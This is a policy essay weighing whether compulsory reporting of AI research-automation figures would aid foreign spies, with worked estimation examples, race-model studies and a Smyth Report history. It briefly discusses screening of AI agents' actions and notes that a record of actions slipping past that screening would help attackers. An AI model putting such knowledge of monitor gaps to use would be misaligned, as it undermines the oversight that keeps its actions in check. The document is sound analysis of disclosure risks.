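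Customers can't observe how an AI company divides decisions between people and AI, and a foreign service would need a senior source or access to internal documents to get the full picture. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already gives a rough public account for one company. It reports that people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents write. A foreign service would learn little from a survey that confirmed this, but it would learn something new from one that showed a change.

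The form of the report also affects how much it reveals. Chan and colleagues suggest running the survey each time a company makes a major decision. If the company filed a separate entry for each decision, a reader could see when it had approved a large training run, even if no entry mentioned a technique. An annual average would hide the dates. Someone who stole the decision memos would learn more than either version reveals, including what the company had decided and why.

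### Capital share of research spending

The capital share is the percentage of a company's research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

The total includes pay and other costs. As AI systems take over more of the work, the company should spend a larger share of the total on computing and a smaller share on people. But computing's share also rises if the company starts a larger training run or if chips become more expensive, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean more automation.

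By itself the percentage doesn't reveal how much the company spends, but a spy could combine it with an estimate of the wage bill. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can gather information on headcount and hiring from public sources such as LinkedIn. Suppose a foreign service estimates that a company pays its research staff $2 billion a year, and ignores other costs. If the company reports a capital share of 80%, its research computing costs:

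$2 billion × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = $8 billion

If the share rises to 90% the next year and the wage bill stays the same, the cost is $18 billion. These numbers are invented, and the method is rough. A wage bill of $3 billion instead of $2 billion would raise every estimate by half. But a metric rated moderately sensitive would still have let the spy estimate the company's total resources. Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power as highly sensitive partly because it would allow the same estimate.

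Staff talk probably wouldn't reveal the capital share, but stolen financial records would. Companies may also end up publishing some of the relevant information. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and listed companies have to publish accounts. The accounts would help a spy estimate research spending, but might not show how much of it went on computing.

### What the companies already publish

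In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published more about AI research automation than any law required. On 17 September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

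The company also explained its method. It drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, included all of this. It appeared at 7:19 a.m. Beijing time on 18 September, when it was still the afternoon of the 17th in California. A Chinese intelligence officer could have read the figures and the method in Chinese on the day of publication.

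Anthropic also reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of that used for research carried out by AI itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These figures show a small part of how the company divides its computing power, one of only two metrics that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive.

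Before the index, Anthropic's best-known figure was the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which had passed 80% by May. Fortune reported that Anthropic's engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research had not sped up nearly as much. In an August risk report covered by Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. One reason may be that people still have to review the code, which The Decoder described as the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A spy who had stolen only the code figures could have badly overestimated the company's progress, and its public statements would have corrected the mistake.

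According to OpenAI's September report, by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period.

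The report even includes changes in how OpenAI divided its computing power. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. From these percentages, a reader can work out how large the two groups were before the change. If A is the Astra-class amount and B is the amount for other models:

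0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models therefore accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used in the work OpenAI analysed. The company had already imposed other restrictions in July, so this may not have been their normal share. But OpenAI volunteered the information, and it belongs to one of the two most sensitive categories.

### What a rule would add to voluntary figures

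If a law required Anthropic to report its index at the same time as publishing it, a foreign service would learn no new number from the report. Any added risk would have to come from the figure's official status, because people may trust a filing more than a blog post.

A disclosure law could reveal something new to a foreign service if Anthropic would otherwise stop publishing. If there is a 90% chance that it would publish next quarter's figure without a law, the law affects what a spy learns only in the other 10% of cases. Those cases probably aren't typical, because a company has the strongest motive to withhold a figure when something important has happened, such as a jump from 26% to 60%, and that is when a foreign service would most want to see it. But withholding the figure would not hide everything, since a company that suddenly stopped publishing after doing so every quarter would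 invite suspicion.

The same rule would add more at companies that publish less. Anthropic has urged other leading developers to release similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, but a spy can't work out from that what share of Google's AI research its models lead.

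A law could also require companies to publish the figures regularly. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly and OpenAI has promised to stay transparent, but neither is obliged to follow through, and OpenAI says it will balance transparency against protecting proprietary information. OpenAI still wants a law that would make companies track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. This is some evidence that it considers such figures safe to release, though it presumably has in mind a rule it would accept.

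A spy would probably learn more from common definitions than from regular publication. Anthropic's index measures the share of research work that Claude leads, while OpenAI's 3.1 figure compares the working time of agents and people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the OpenAI figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. Nobody can tell from the two numbers which company has automated more of its research. If both companies had to use the same definition, legislators could compare them, and so could a foreign service deciding which one to target.

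Some groundwork for a common standard exists, since OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, which also developed Anthropic's scale. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons could mislead if companies collect their data differently.

The companies have published some unflattering results without being legally required to. OpenAI disclosed that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It has begun publishing reports of unexpected AI behaviour, starting with six incidents. But companies can choose which weaknesses to disclose and how to present them. Chan and colleagues think some might understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention.

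Outside reviewers have already found problems in voluntary reporting. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also thought the report missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to its own staff's. A law could require this kind of check at every large developer.

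Disclosing more about failures would carry a different risk from disclosing the pace of research. Anthropic says it screens every action its agents take, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That ratio doesn't show an attacker what the screening misses, but a detailed record of actions that slipped through might. Such a record would be useful even to a hacker with no interest in how fast the company's research was going.

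### IFP's case that the sensitivity is manageable

IFP divides the information it wants companies to share into five categories, drawing partly on *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The first covers general AI capabilities and the science of AI, including how much a model improves as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning, and how much of recent progress came from better data or better algorithms. The other four cover abilities relevant to AI research, each company's own automation, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave.

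IFP thinks industry-level technical metrics are probably "well understood by most or all frontier AI companies" in the United States and China, so publishing them should not change the balance between the two countries. For company-level figures, it argues instead that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. It does not claim that Chinese companies already know these figures.

The first argument is plausible, but IFP calls its premise likely without demonstrating it. Its examples are older publications, such as OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper and Google's 2022 research on how performance depends on computing power, data and model design. These show that American companies used to publish such findings, but they don't establish what Chinese companies know about today's methods. Better evidence comes from Chinese developers' own work, including the reinforcement learning technique that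 DeepSeek published before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. IFP also estimates that China is only about eight months behind in model capabilities, and it could hardly stay that close without understanding much of the science.

Other parts of IFP's report make the premise less certain. It puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold. Some techniques work much better at larger scale, so a Chinese company may be able to estimate, but not measure, how they behave in the largest training runs. IFP also cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. If distillation explains that much of China's position, Chinese developers may have matched some American results without learning how the American companies achieved them.

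Even if the premise is right, it doesn't cover facts about individual companies. A Chinese researcher may understand why AI systems speed up coding but not know what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to its internal agents. IFP itself wants American intelligence agencies to devote resources to Chinese AI companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems, because it considers tracking their research a vital interest. Chinese agencies presumably have the same interest in American companies.

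IFP thinks the benefits of disclosing company-level figures outweigh their commercial sensitivity, because legislators and the public could respond better if they knew how far each company had automated its research. IFP may well be right, but it does not estimate what a foreign service would gain from the figures, so it has not shown that the added risk is small.

IFP also does not recommend a law requiring companies to disclose these figures. It wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to share them, and would limit compulsory public disclosure to information related to risk management. Lawmakers who want to require figures on automation therefore can't cite IFP in support of a mandate, even though it favours publishing the figures.

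It does support some compulsory reporting to the government. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require a company to report if a model it uses only internally had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate advanced AI research. A foreign service might hear of this from an employee, but it couldn't find out by using the model, because nobody outside the company has access. If the model had only just shown the ability, the report could easily arrive before any leak.

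IFP would exempt some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs from public disclosure, particularly where companies outside the United States lack comparable knowledge. The exemption is sensible but would be hard to apply, because a company does not know whether a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou has made the same discovery and kept it secret. American intelligence agencies might sometimes know, if they had good sources there, but they would be reluctant to say so.

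## Why might an official report be worth more to a spy than a leak?

Rumours, former staff and a company's own blog posts may already have given a foreign intelligence service a rough idea of how much AI systems have sped up the company's research. Objectors to mandatory reporting can still argue that an official figure would be worth more, because it would be more precise and easier to believe. If they are right, a report could add to the risk even when the fact it contains has already leaked.

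Companies and trade associations have come close to making this argument in their comments on proposed rules. In September, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed requiring developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it regularly. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a trade association for computer and internet companies, called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for a safer way to submit it than email. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), from a software industry association, mentioned recent breaches of government data and warned against emailing an encrypted file and then its password, since anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted the reports kept secure and exempt from freedom of information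 requests.

All three worried about how the government would store the reports. They presumably thought a thief would want them, but didn't explain why the reports would be worth more than what the thief could learn elsewhere.

The same gap appears in the debate over California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes a joint letter from CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. The groups called quarterly summaries of risk from internal use unnecessary, and said the state would have to protect the summaries from criminals and "foreign adversaries". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) opposed mandatory disclosures that would give adversaries "a roadmap", but it meant a roadmap for getting round a model's safeguards,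 not information about the pace of research.

None of these comments argues that an official report is more precise or credible than a leak. To make that argument in full, an objector would have to draw on the features of the reports themselves.

### What an official report offers a spy

A company can calculate a figure from its own records, while an employee chatting at a conference can only guess. The company's figure also covers the whole company. AI might have tripled the speed of a team that writes code but barely helped one that mostly waits for experiments to finish, so a spy whose only source was on the first team would badly overestimate the company's progress.

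Official reports also arrive on a schedule. An intelligence service that has found a way to steal one can expect another three months later, whereas an informant may change jobs or stop talking. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, mainly to reduce the work involved, but less frequent reports would also leave a thief with older figures. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS wanted extra reports between the quarterly ones to capture sudden breakthroughs.

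Extra reports would help officials notice a breakthrough, but the existence of an extra report would suggest that something important had happened. Charnock and colleagues describe a proposal with a similar problem, in which a report's depth would depend on how much a model's capability or risk had increased since the previous report. Someone who saw only the report's length could guess whether the company had made a big advance.

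Stable definitions make it easier to follow a trend. If a company always overstates its speed-up by 10 percentage points, and its reported figure rises from 40% to 70%, the true increase is still 30 points. Rumours from different people in different quarters can't be compared this way, because each person may mean something different by "faster". Consistent measurement across companies, which CCIA and SIIA both wanted for computing power, would likewise help a spy compare one company with another.

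Finally, a company may face a penalty for lying in an official report, while someone who exaggerates at a party usually doesn't. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Large developers under the law have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Reputational damage may be a stronger deterrent, since a filing is a written record that regulators can compare with later events.

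### An illustrative example: five rumours and one report

An example with invented numbers helps show the value of precision. A foreign intelligence service wants to know how much AI has sped up a company's research, where 100% means the research goes twice as fast. It has heard five rumours, each with a standard error of 40 percentage points, which is roughly how far off each typically is.

If the rumours were independent, their mistakes would tend to cancel out. But people in the same industry repeat the same gossip, so suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the five then has an error of:

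40 × √((1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5) ≈ 31 points

Collecting more rumours hardly helps, because part of the error is common to all of them. However many the service hears, the error never falls below 40 × √0.5, or about 28 points.

Now suppose the service gets hold of an official report that has an error of 10 points and is independent of the rumours. It gives each source a weight of one divided by its squared error, so that the more precise source counts for more. The combined error is:

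1 ÷ √(1/31² + 1/10²) ≈ 9.5 points

The objectors' argument is strongest here, because one report reduces the error by more than two-thirds, which no number of rumours could do.

The result changes if the company has already published its own estimate. If that estimate has an error of 15 points and is independent of the service's other sources, the service's error is about 13.5 points before it sees the report.

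| What the service already has | Error without the report | Error with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Five rumours | 31 points | 9.5 points |
| Five rumours and a published estimate | 13.5 points | 8 points |

The report now reduces the error by about 5.5 points, compared with 21.5 when the service had only rumours. Even 5.5 is probably an overestimate, because the company would use many of the same records for its published estimate and the report, so the two would share some mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the report reduces the combined error only to about 9.4 points. If the company copies its published estimate into the report, the report doesn't reduce the error at all.

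The objectors are right that a report is usually worth more to a spy than gossip, but it may be worth less than a stolen document. A spy who steals the internal spreadsheet behind a report gets the same figures, perhaps with more detail and without the company lawyers' careful wording.

### Using a report to test other sources

A report can also help a service decide which of its other sources to trust. For example, a service might have an informant who either has access to company records, with an error of 15 points, or only repeats gossip, with an error of 40. The service considers these two possibilities equally likely. The informant puts the speed-up at 55%, and the company then reports 60%, with an error of 10 points as before.

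An informant with access is about 2.2 times as likely to come this close as one who repeats gossip. The service should therefore raise its estimate that the informant has access from 50% to about 69%. If the informant is equally close on four quarterly reports, and the errors are independent, the estimate rises to about 96%.

If an informant's figure on pace matches the official report, a spy service can put more trust in what the same informant says about training methods, even though the reports contain no methods. It can also drop an informant whose claim of 150% the report contradicts, and stop wasting time and money on bad leads. This may be the most serious version of the objection, because a harmless-looking figure on pace could help the service steal techniques.

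However, an informant such as a finance manager could report the company's overall speed-up correctly every quarter and know nothing about how it trains its models. An intelligence service can also run the same test with figures that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published voluntarily.

### When a better estimate changes nothing

An intelligence service may want precise figures for their own sake, but the figures do harm only if they change what someone does. A foreign government might use a figure on research speed to decide how much to spend on its own AI programme, which company's approach to copy, or whom to steal from.

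Suppose the government would start an expensive crash programme only if its best estimate of the speed-up rose above 100%. If the errors are those in the earlier example and follow a bell curve, the chance that the report raises the estimate above 100% depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| What the service already has | Best estimate before the report | Chance that the report raises it above 100% |
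|---|---|---|
| Five rumours | 60% | 9% |
| Five rumours | 90% | 37% |
| Five rumours and a published estimate | 60% | Less than 0.1% |
| Five rumours and a published estimate | 90% | 18% |

Even a modestly more precise estimate can matter if a foreign government is close to a spending decision. The report is almost certain to make no difference if the company has already published an estimate and the government is far from changing its mind. Outsiders rarely know a government's threshold for spending, and it may not have set one, so it is cautious to assume that these decisions are sometimes close.

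The reply is stronger for decisions about what to copy, because a figure on research speed contains no method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) relies on a similar distinction. It proposes requiring companies to disclose that a model has reached a major new capability, without any proprietary details of how. The federal government's AI safety institute could make the announcement to keep the company anonymous.

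Anonymity would give limited protection when only a few companies could have built the model, since a spy could match the announcement with staff gossip. Knowing that something is possible can also be enough to save a competitor time, as developers showed when they reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within months. But a competitor would learn much less from a company-wide speed-up figure than from an announcement of a specific capability. The speed-up could come from better coding tools, more computing power or a new way of organising teams, and the competitor wouldn't know which to try.

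A figure showing that one company had pulled well ahead could help an intelligence service choose a target. It would be more useful to a service with few hackers or informants to spare, since a well-resourced one probably tries to get into all the leading American companies already.

### How a report can mislead

The example assumed that the report was honest and had a known error of 10 points. A service that combined the report with the five rumours would give it about 91% of the weight. If the company had understated its speed-up by 40 points, the service's estimate would be about 36 points too low, yet the service would be more confident in it than in its estimate from the rumours alone.

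Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports about its internal models, which could let the company understate the risks. They still think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could count against them later. That seems too optimistic for figures on research automation, since a company might want a low figure to avoid regulation or a high one to impress investors.

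A company can also mislead without lying, for example by reporting only its growth in code output, which at Anthropic has far outpaced the speed-up in research. SIIA warned that the benchmarks regulators were likely to use are "imperfect proxies" and that companies could game some of them. It also expected the preferred benchmarks to change, which would interrupt the trends that make regular reports useful to a spy.

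SB 53's ban on false statements may not apply to productivity figures. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, so a misleading productivity figure would violate it only if it affected one of these. Legislators also dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030. A foreign intelligence service that knew this would have less reason to trust the report than its official status suggests.

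Better checks on reported figures are possible. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of using them internally. If auditors checked reported figures in a similar way, legislators could rely on them more, and so could a spy who stole them. It is a poor defence of mandatory reporting to say that the reports would be too unreliable to help a spy, because they wouldn't help legislators much either.

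### Would an accurate figure calm a rival state or make it race?

Governments have good reasons to want information about each other's AI progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, recommends that they track AI development abroad and require reports from companies at home. Much of the information about other countries now reaches them late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI companies, assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only once the company deploys them. An official report on internal models could shorten that delay.

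An official report could calm a government that would otherwise assume the worst. In the earlier example, the service used five rumours to estimate the speed-up at 60%, with an error of 31 points. A cautious government might plan for the top of the 95% range, about 121%, and start its crash programme. If an official report also gives 60%, the best estimate stays the same, but the top of the range falls to about 79%, below the government's threshold of 100% for starting the programme.

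An official report can calm a rival government only if that government believes it, and the same credibility makes the report valuable to a spy. A low figure from a company with an obvious motive to understate its progress would not reassure a rival.

Economists and political scientists have studied these effects using game theory, working out how competitors would behave under stated assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to adopt a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each state can move faster by taking less care, at the risk of a disaster that would harm every state. In their model, revealing the competitors' capabilities reduces competition if the states turn out to be far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they turn out to be close.

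The harm a report does also depends on how hostile the states are to each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of this kind, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. If they are highly hostile and the gap is small, it cuts corners on safety. An accurate report would therefore do the most harm when it showed a hostile government that its own program was only slightly behind.

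Knowing the size of the gap could also help two states reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Governments that disagreed about the gap would struggle to tell whether a pact could work, and credible reports might help resolve that disagreement.

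Accurate information could also help competitors to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if the others did. If they can't monitor each other properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for the others to give up. A believable report that one had stopped might end the wait sooner, but a figure showing faster research would give the others no reason to stop.

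In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race in which they could develop AI safely or unsafely. Falling behind encouraged unsafe choices. Rivals' earlier moves also influenced these choices, but volunteers' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict them. This gives some support to the fear that a report could make a rival race, though volunteers in a game don't have ministries, budgets or intelligence services. The paper also recommends more transparency as a way to reduce the pressure.

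Charnock and colleagues recognise that if a company suddenly devotes more computing power to its internal models, its competitors could speed up. They consider the overall risk minimal because transparency also improves outside oversight of a company's safety practices. That answer is reasonable for American companies under the same regulators but much weaker for a foreign government, because California's regulators can't stop China from racing.

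China's best public models are only months behind America's, and relations between the two countries are tense. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that rivals will cut corners on safety in a situation close to this one. Chinese officials can already see the gap between public models, but they would learn more about how it is likely to change from a figure on research speed. If they learned that American research was accelerating quickly, they might decide that catching up was hopeless, or that they had to act before the gap grew. A figure showing little acceleration would be much more likely to reassure them, so the reporting rule's effect on a rival could change from one quarter to the next.

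## What happened when the United States published an account of the atomic bomb project?

On 12 August 1945, three days after the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department published an official account of how the Manhattan Project, its secret wartime programme, had built the bomb. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, was a Princeton physicist and a consultant to the project. In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other case in which a government released a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. Soviet spies had already penetrated the project, so the case offers some evidence of what a credible official account adds to stolen knowledge.

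### Why the government published it

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, proposed the report in 1944. They thought Americans would need basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens," Smyth wrote in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain the subject to everyone else.

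General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted to stop leaks. About 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and after Hiroshima many of them would want to talk about it. Groves told them they could discuss anything in the published account, but disclosing anything else could bring severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He had earlier tried to ban all local press coverage of Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, and found that reporters dug up a lot anyway. Reporters who got even a very limited story tended to be satisfied. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, project officials also expected a selective release to make the remaining secrets easier to keep.

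If Groves was right, the report reduced leaks from talkative staff. Its added risk would then be smaller than the value of its contents to Soviet readers, because they would have learned more from those leaks without it. Nobody can measure this effect, because we can't observe what would have leaked if the report had not been published.

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, did not understand at first why the Americans wanted to publish, and was alarmed when he read the manuscript. Groves and Conant persuaded him that such a report might be necessary to protect the essential facts. President Truman approved its release on 9 August.

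### What Smyth could include

Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on written criteria. An item had to be important for understanding the project, or of real scientific interest and use to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded.
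- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The second and fourth conditions are early tests of whether disclosure adds risk, and the second treats the project's success as public knowledge. Groves's team was still adjusting the wording on 31 July, when, as Wellerstein notes, it changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

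The weakness of these rules is that they apply to each item separately. Critics at the time thought the overall picture, including which methods of making bomb material had worked, would lead any competent team to the details. Groves expected foreign scientists to get that picture from newspapers anyway, and worried more about the details.

The report therefore contained a lot of nuclear physics and much less chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. In April 1945 Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, that he would have to remove the approaches to designing the weapon itself. His chapter on gaseous diffusion is a good example of what remained. This process separates uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Wellerstein points out that the chapter looks detailed to an untrained reader but gives no hint of how to make the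 barriers. Smyth barely mentioned that the gas corrodes almost everything it touches, and he left out the solution, which was to coat the equipment with nickel.

Smyth's account also left out implosion, the use of explosives to compress a plutonium core. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the science behind the account and submitted a book about it in 1946. Security concerns delayed the book until 1948, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, and the physicists agreed to drop their discussion of implosion. It isn't clear where they got the idea, but they had written about it even though the official account left it out.

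Wellerstein considers the report's emphasis on physics misleading, because it gave readers a false idea of what building a bomb involved. Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, objects to the report being called a misinformation coup and maintains that its contents were accurate. Both can be right, since an account can be lopsided even if every statement in it is true.

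### What Soviet intelligence already had

By 1942 Soviet intelligence had a copy of the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee had concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a Briton who spied for the Soviet Union, according to David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. The stolen report helped persuade Stalin to resume nuclear research.

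Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, later supplied much more. In April 1945 Moscow told its intelligence chief in New York that Fuchs's latest material was "of great value". It covered the explosive method of setting off the bomb and included the first information Moscow had received from him about separating uranium electromagnetically. In June, two months before the Smyth Report came out, Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on its design.

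Smyth's published account contained far less about the weapon's design than Moscow already had, but very few people could use the stolen material. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, saw the intelligence from Britain but could not share it with other scientists. Some of his senior colleagues later worked from Fuchs's description, but most of the scientists and engineers who joined the project after Hiroshima presumably never saw any of the stolen material.

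Soviet officials also had trouble deciding what to believe. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared that the information from Britain was planted. Even with Fuchs's description, Kurchatov's deputy Yulii Khariton and his colleagues had to check everything themselves because they could not be sure it was reliable.

### The Russian edition

Soviet officials had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by mid-November 1945, about three months after the American release. The state railway publishing house issued it on 30 January 1946 in about 30,000 copies, many of which went to scientists and engineers on the Soviet bomb project. The report gave them a common account of how the Americans had built the bomb, which they could discuss without revealing that their country had spies at Los Alamos.

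The book even reached a Soviet prison camp, where Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the future novelist, had a copy for two nights. He later gave a talk on it to about ten fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell. One of them, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, was an expert on the effects of radiation but, by Solzhenitsyn's account, knew nothing of the bomb. He could still fill in some parts that Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. If the story is accurate, it supports Smyth and Tolman's judgement that a competent scientist could work out much of the basic physics.

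A few Soviet officials already had this knowledge, but the translation gave it to thousands of people who could use it. Anyone estimating the added risk would have missed this if they had asked only whether "the Soviet Union" already knew something. Disclosure could do the same with AI secrets, for example if an intelligence service had stolen a document but was withholding it from its country's AI developers to protect its source.

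The Smyth Report could also have reassured Soviet officials that their spies were right about the main methods, which would fit the argument that an official account is easier to believe than a leak. But Smyth had left out the bomb's design, so the report could not confirm the most valuable part of what Fuchs had supplied, and Khariton's team still had to check it.

### The deleted sentence about reactor poisoning

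The best evidence that Soviet specialists read the report carefully involves a single sentence about the reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs. A reactor depends on a chain reaction, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. The splitting also creates new substances, some of which interfere with the reaction, an effect physicists call poisoning.

The War Department printed about 1,000 copies of the first edition in August 1945. In it, Smyth explained poisoning in general terms and added that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors were then called piles). Groves had considered this remark a borderline secret but had let it through. It would have been a useful warning to a foreign engineer, because a team that expects the problem can design for it.

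Princeton University Press published a new edition that September. It kept the general explanation of poisoning but omitted the sentence about Hanford, so anyone who compared the two editions could see which part American officials regretted publishing.

The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, yet their version included, word for word, the sentence deleted from that edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this when he reviewed the translation in 1948. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical specialist had gone through the report in great detail, and that the information about Hanford was certainly compromised. Some historians think the deletion only drew Soviet attention to the importance of the problem.

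Kramish's evidence supports the first conclusion well, since the translators evidently used both editions. It is weaker evidence that the deletion itself taught them anything. They may have started with the August text, updated it from the Princeton edition, and kept the extra sentence without thinking much about it. The translation also does not show that Soviet engineers changed a reactor's design because of the warning. The deletion had little chance of working anyway, because a British government edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 both kept the sentence.

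Soviet readers could recover the exact words only because the Americans had already published them. Someone who sees only the redacted version of an AI report might learn which subject is sensitive, but not what the company wrote about it.

### How much did the report help?

People who knew the field disagreed about how much the report gave away. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist, called its details "invaluable" to any country starting atomic work, because nothing matters more in a large research programme than knowing which approaches can succeed. He still thought publishing it was wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to leaks. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Von Hippel thinks that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

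Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Wellerstein is right that nobody could have built a bomb from Smyth's account, but Goldschmidt was thinking of a team that had to choose between several expensive methods. Holloway's history of the Soviet project records several occasions when Soviet scientists consulted the report about an obstacle. Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet scientists used both secret and public information to choose between the possibilities, and also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

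It is hard to say how much time any of this saved, because the Soviet project was also short of materials. During the war, Kurchatov did not have enough uranium for a reactor. After Hiroshima, Stalin promised him anything he asked for, and the project obtained uranium from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and mines in Central Asia that used prison labour. The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first plutonium production reactor in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the crash programme began. The Americans had taken about as long without spies or a published account, but they had a much larger industrial base and had not just suffered a German invasion.

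The Soviet designers used the Nagasaki design for that first test instead of one of their own because they feared execution if it failed. Von Hippel cites Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) for this. Spies had supplied the design, so espionage almost certainly helped the weapon designers more than the Smyth Report did. The report was probably more useful to the engineers who had to build reactors and separation plants without access to the stolen papers.

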